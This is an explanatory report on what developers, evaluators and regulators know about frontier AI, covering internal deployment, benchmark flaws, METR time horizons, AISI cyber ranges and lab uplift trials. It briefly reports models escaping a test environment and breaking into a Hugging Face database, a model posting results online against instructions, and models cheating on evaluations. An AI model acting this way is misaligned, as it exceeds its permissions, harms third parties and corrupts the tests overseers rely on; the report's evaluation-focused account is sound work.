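# What developers and regulators know about frontier AI systems, and how they find out

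## Why frontier AI systems are poorly understood, and by whom

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, together with the tools and software it runs with. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models. People use them to write software, answer technical questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and often cannot explain why it gave one answer and not another. Governments know less than developers do, and the public usually knows least.

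### Abilities that nobody wrote down

Much of the difficulty comes from how developers make these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean a vast quantity of data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. During pre-training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

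The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. In this second stage, called post-training, the model learns from examples of good answers and then from rewards. The rewards are used to adjust the weights so that the model produces more outputs like those that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Finally, the developer connects the model to a chat window, a web browser, a memory and filters against harmful requests.

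Engineers don't write rules for translating Portuguese or finding a flaw in a web server at any point in this sequence. The developer chooses the data, the network's design and the rewards, and optimisation sets the weights. A network that has learned some chemistry predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't, so training pushes it to learn chemistry and anything else in the data that helps with prediction, whether or not the developer wanted it to. The developer therefore has to test the network after training to find out what it has made, and tests find only what somebody thought to look for.

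Developers have some control over what a model learns. Post-training aimed at mathematics or programming usually makes a model better at it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats. But the target of training only partly matches what the developer wants. A model can predict words well without being accurate or helpful, and the safety training that should close this gap does not cover every input. Some models that refuse a harmful request will comply when a user rephrases it in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data.

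### Three causes of ignorance

Bengio and colleagues sort the obstacles to managing AI risks into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design. The first two matter most in explaining who knows what, along with the speed of development, which the group classes under institutional design. Market failures also contribute, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, which gives it some reason to leave things unmeasured.

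The scientific gaps affect everyone. Researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, because the model spreads what it has learned across an enormous number of weights. A developer can read all the weights and still not know what they do together. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must state how probable a particular failure is, but nobody can yet do this for frontier AI systems.

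Information asymmetries are a different problem, because developers have the knowledge and outsiders lack it. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how the model performed on internal tests. They have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this, such as security and protecting trade secrets, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed copyrighted material, for example. Outsiders cannot fill the gap by building a comparable model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at the recent rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

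Findings about frontier AI also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that the difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) used a doubling time of roughly four months. The two figures may rest on somewhat different measurements. Over a year, difficulty would grow a little more than threefold at the first rate and eightfold at the second, and major legislation typically takes several years. Changes in technique can also make rules outdated. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers increasingly improve ability by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which such a threshold does not count.

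The remedy depends on the cause. If a law forced developers to disclose everything they know, regulators would still understand why a model behaves as it does no better than its developer does. Better science would help regulators only if someone shared the findings with them. Knowledge from either source also has to be renewed with each new model.

Together these causes produce what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, society may suffer damage that the rules would have prevented. Waiting helps a government learn only where evidence builds up by itself. That probably happens with fraud using AI-generated voices, since victims complain, but mostly not with a model that never leaves the company. This is one argument for early rules that mainly produce information,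 such as requirements for testing, disclosure and incident reporting. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to adopt such measures, though Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

### The life of a model

While a model is being trained, its developer watches the prediction errors fall and runs interim tests, but outsiders usually do not know the model exists. They may find out by accident. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing software exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing such a model (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026).

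Next, or even before training is complete, the developer's own staff put Alder to work. In this internal deployment, they can use a version with more power and fewer restraints than any customer gets. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents (models that act through tools towards a goal) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that these agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. They report that monitoring software picks out the suspicious ones and staff read only around 50 in full, so even the developer relies mostly on software to learn what happens at this stage.

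AI models that a company uses only internally can still affect people outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. A day earlier it had disclosed that another unreleased model had reached the internet and posted its own test results there against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public had never had access to any of these models.

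Before release, Alder's developer runs its main tests and may invite outside evaluators, who typically send the model questions over the internet for days or weeks. The public learns the results when the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Once Alder is on sale, millions of people try things that no tester thought of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that no single actor sees everything, because the developer's teams have the deepest technical access but users and outside researchers run into behaviour that controlled tests may never bring out.

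| Stage | Developer | Outside evaluator | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, settings, interim test results | Usually nothing | Usually nothing about this model | Nothing, short of a leak |
| Internal deployment | Logs of the model's work, alerts, incidents | Nothing by default; much more during a rare stay inside the company | General policies, risk summaries and incident reports, where a law demands them | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |
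| Pre-release testing | All results, and the model's internals | Mostly the model's outputs, for days or weeks | What the developer shares, and any tests by a government institute | Nothing until the system card appears |
| Public use | Records of use on its own services | The released version, with its safeguards | Documents due at release, complaints, press, research | The released version and the system card |

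Models do not always follow this order. Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 partner organisations in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Internal use also does not end when a model is released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed whenever it does work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems available only inside the company. A disclosure rule using this narrower definition would not cover a public model that writes the training code for its successor.

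### Why a regulator may not know that a model exists

A regulator learns about a released product without asking, because customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company doesn't get this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper compared the rules of the European Union, California and New York with a federal bill in the United States, as they stood in January 2026. They conclude that none would let a regulator independently establish which internal systems exist, what those systems can do, or how staff use them.

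Regulators face a partly circular problem with internal models. An agency normally determines whether a rule covers a company's activity before it demands documents and judges compliance. For an internal model, the agency needs facts such as the computing power used in training to make that determination, but it cannot compel the company to reveal them until it has established that the rule applies. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is the clearest example. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but an official would have to know which developer to ask. The bill also treats a system as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would never apply to a model that never leaves.

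State laws go further by requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these summaries contain no underlying data for a regulator to check. In other dangerous industries, the government gets involved earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

It would be too strong to say that governments have no idea. They can safely assume that every leading developer has something better than what it sells, and Bengio and colleagues say as much. How much better is the part they cannot establish. In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Unnamed insiders talking to a news site are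 weak evidence for the size of a gap, and it is telling that officials have little better. Pistillo and colleagues, in the same month, still described what companies disclose about the work they hand to internal agents as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own metrics. (Their employer, Apollo Research, tests AI systems for a living and so has some stake in outside scrutiny, but the description fits the other sources.)

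### Access levels

What outside evaluators can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them the full model, so they can read and change the values that pass through the network as it runs, and retrain it towards any objective.

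Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once, while an evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the rate directly from the text of that answer. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model's refusals hide. But deeper access increases the risk of leaks, since a skilled outsider can use those same probabilities to work out parts of the model's design. This trade-off largely disappears for models whose weights anyone can download, but the weights of many of the most capable models are not public.

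Evaluators also need enough time and background information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even deep access to a model reveals little about how its developer uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators work inside the companies, which a few have now briefly done.

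### What to ask of any piece of evidence

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. This figure measures authorship, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that it is uncertain how figures of this type relate to research progress.

Who did the measuring also matters. A developer that reports on itself picks the metric and can drop it later. An outside evaluator is more independent but may need the developer's permission to test the next model.

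The third question is what access the evaluators had, and for how long. This matters much more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If evaluators got a model to do something dangerous in three days of black-box access, the model can do it, but if they failed, the model may be incapable of it or they may have needed more time or access.

Good test scores can be badly misleading about how a model will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

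## Tests of what models can do

The standard tests that missed the warmer models' mistakes were capability evaluations, in which evaluators give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that evaluators reuse to compare models. Developers put benchmark scores near the top of their announcements. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, cites at least eight benchmarks. One of them, GDPval v2, is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot verify the score.

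### How evaluators make a score

Test designers first have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with a stored one, and in programming, it can run the model's code and check the results. A person or another model has to grade an essay or a business plan, and graders don't always agree.

A language model only produces text, so for longer tasks evaluators connect it to software called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold carries out the model's commands, returns the results and manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. Evaluators also limit how much computing the model can use, usually by capping the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) it reads and writes. Because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, they also have to decide how many times to run it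 on each task.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, tests a new model. Staff try the model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold and fix failures caused by the setup. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. They check whether it ran out of tokens, and human reviewers examine any runs in which it may have cheated. The runs should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need repairs, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, longer than Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

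### Why most scores are lower bounds

The effort to draw out a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on the day of the model's release in September 2026, gives two results for the model. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort with a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, and the run cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

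People usually compare the 62.7% with 99.9%, but Astra got the higher score at a lower effort setting, where it scored only 54.8% on the standard harness. More effort did not always raise the score. On the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). The standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with a competitor's model. But the higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do, and anyone who had seen only the lower one would have badly underestimated the model.

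The computing budget has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual caps on computing changed how capable its agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. Two institutes with different caps could therefore honestly report different rates of progress.

Scaffolds sometimes matter much less. When METR (2026) moved from its own software to Inspect, a framework that AISI built, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. Its estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes of human work to 78, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and the older GPT-4o did significantly better with one scaffold than with the other, and on a newer set of tasks the differences were tiny.

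A capable model can fail a test because of the wrong scaffold, too few tokens, or too little time or access. This is a problem for developers, who often want to use a failed test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Calling a score a lower bound also assumes that the test is sound. A score can be too high if the model saw the answers in training, the setup accidentally helps it, or it cheats, as AISI found models doing in all of its cyber evaluations.

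### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon score close to 100% and researchers replace the test with a harder one. Because the new scores don't connect to the old ones, nobody could trace progress from the models of 2019 to those of 2025.

METR put easy and hard tests on a common scale by measuring how long people take to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

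To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks run from a second or so to many hours. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the logarithm of the task's length into a probability of success:

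p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model on its chart, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two estimates are enough to find β in the formula. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β times log₂(289/27) equals the natural logarithm of 4, and β is 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.405. Each doubling of the task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. For an 8-hour (480-minute) task, log₂(289/480) is about −0.73, and the formula gives a success rate of about 43%.

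The curve is surprisingly flat. The model's success rate is only seven percentage points lower on a task two-thirds longer than its horizon, and its horizon drops from nearly five hours at 50% reliability to under half an hour at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar doesn't measure reliable performance, and he considers unreliability the main problem with these systems. The numbers for Opus 4.5 partly support him. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable, because it lies far outside the range where the curve has good data, and METR says a few broken tasks could swing any estimate at that level. METR also expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends look alike.

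A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and thinks that an expert who did know it would often be quicker.

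The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or about two to 21 hours. If the slope stays the same, those limits imply between 30% and 64% success on an 8-hour task. A larger set of tasks in January 2026 moved the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729 minutes. It also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the faster trend came from the choice of tasks.

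### When the tasks are no longer hard enough

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which made it impossible to tell whether progress had really accelerated. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally either in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

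In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider robust. They were 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate and counting them as successes raises it. Neither choice is obviously right, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

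Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's replacement, which has much longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

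### Worn-out and faulty tests

A difficult mathematics test can become too easy for the best models in little more than a year. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The first score was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026 in a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Most of the gain is real, because corrections alone could not plausibly raise a score from 5% to 97.6%. But the stored answers to some problems were wrong, so a model could have lost points for correct answers.

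Programming tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding ability, asks a model to fix real bugs in public software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That percentage applies only to the audited problems, but it means that at least 82 of the 500 were faulty. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty checks lowered scores and the exposure in training raised them, so it's hard to tell whether a published score was too high or too low.

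Researchers call this leakage contamination, and one way to estimate its effect is to rebuild a test from newer material. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI was worried about contamination, it built an internal version from flaws dated June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap doesn't prove that Astra had memorised the old answers, because the newer flaws may simply be more difficult, but the perfect score was clearly a poor guide to how Astra would do with new flaws. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, uses a different method to keep models from relying on memorised answers. Its FrontierCyber suite, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a security objective on current commercial software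 or hardware, with no flaw planted for it to find.

### Whether test tasks resemble work

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its answers are correct and haven't leaked. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that METR's method provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can mark every METR task, there are no other people or AI agents to deal with, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have consequences. He also argues that METR timed too few people, and that those people were too similar to its own staff.

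METR tested some of this in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR also found that agents did considerably worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. So the chart seems to be better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a job they can take over.

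Developers' own records suggest how large the difference is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work below four hours, compared with about a work week on METR's new suite. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times itself, but a tenfold gap seems too large to be explained by measurement error alone.

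Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favor tidy tasks because a program must be able to grade them, and that the gap between METR-style extrapolations and performance on real work is growing. He is persuasive about the size of the gap. But AI is also improving at real work. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

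The most direct check is to give models real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November 2026 on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of benchmark results. One research organisation is a narrow sample of employers, but its staff were well placed to judge whether the work was good enough.

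### The Last Ones

Cybersecurity evaluators long relied on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a planted flaw. AISI still runs a suite of 95 narrow tasks. On the expert-level ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on average and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem explained in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), that such puzzles are less complex than real attacks and barely represent the monitoring a defender would do. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

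"The Last Ones" is a range of this kind. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Where the rate lies in that interval matters more to an attacker who can try only once than to one who can try repeatedly. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. That was double the earlier version's rate, but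 if the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The better evidence of improvement was that the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit, so these results are also lower bounds. The test network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It added that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell strong models apart.

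### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range, called "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would complete the range.

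Two of the three OpenAI models that AISI tested solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation the first time AISI used it. Mathur reported the results on 1 December 2026 in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested shortly before the model's release, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

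| Range | Model | Successful attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

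Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about three in four. The intervals also account only for variation between repeated attempts on the same network, and results on a different network could be quite different.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardened cyber range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave five hours as the time the model needed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI told the models only the objective, and saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

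AISI listed many limits on what the result means:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, which the public versions have.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to incidents.
- One set of Windows security features was off, because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
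- The goal was narrow: to obtain one administrator's credential.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, which is now unusual. It had no cloud services for managing identities, no real users and none of the old systems that build up in a real company.
- A wrongly configured router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords.
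- AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The router error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI designed the range to test whether models could break into the protected part of the network from outside, but the error let them skip some of that work. The result is good evidence of what the models can do once inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they could get in. AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve on them. Both assessments can be right, because AISI's description concerns the models' general ability, while the router error affects what can be concluded from this particular network.

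Some of the limits may make the test harder than reality. Old, unpatched systems usually help an attacker, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

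CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber ability throughout 2026, but progress was still faster than forecast. AISI plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy. The next version will isolate the network more strongly and start some attempts outside the network and others inside it, so that AISI can measure separately how well a model gets in and what it does afterwards.

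## Experiments that measure what people do with AI help

AISI's cyber tests did not show how much the models would help a human attacker. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. A model's exam score can't measure uplift, because no person takes part in the exam.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, but biology novices who could consult models scored only 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading experts averaged 22% without AI. The novices had models from 2025, which may explain some of the gap. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 28% figure, found that models working alone often beat the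 novices they were meant to help. A novice may ask the wrong question, or not notice that an answer is wrong.

A randomised controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the AI or to a control group that has only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in skill and motivation, so a clear difference in results can be attributed to the AI. Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether a novice who succeeded with a chatbot might have found the same help on a website. Researchers also register in advance which outcome they will judge the AI by. If they instead compared the groups on 20 unrelated measures, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the AI had no effect.

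### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it.

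The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters against dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before giving them to the staff who judged the results, so the staff didn't know who had used AI.

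The outcome registered in advance was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five in the control group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks.

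Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate drop in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

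The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and a separate panel of experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With an actual success rate near 6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a doubling of the success rate would take around 300 people per group.

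The finding of "no significant difference" therefore leaves open whether the models were safe. The trial could easily have missed a real and worrying effect, but the interval also includes no effect. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps as separate exercises, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and make the whole sequence work. The result is still evidence against the most alarming claims about mid-2025 models, such as a tenfold uplift for beginners.

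### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Some readers of the trial concluded that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not help novices much. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation by rereading participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their work was a project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

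In one task that begins with planning on a computer, Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key planning decision right. A re-examination of the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that the models had frequently given bad advice. Twelve people completed the task. That is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so poor manual skill probably stopped fewer people than the first count implied. The 41% may overstate the laboratory skill of novices in general, because those who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

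Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That seems likely, but it is an inference from the quality of the advice, and the trial showed that novices don't always get good advice from a model or use it well.

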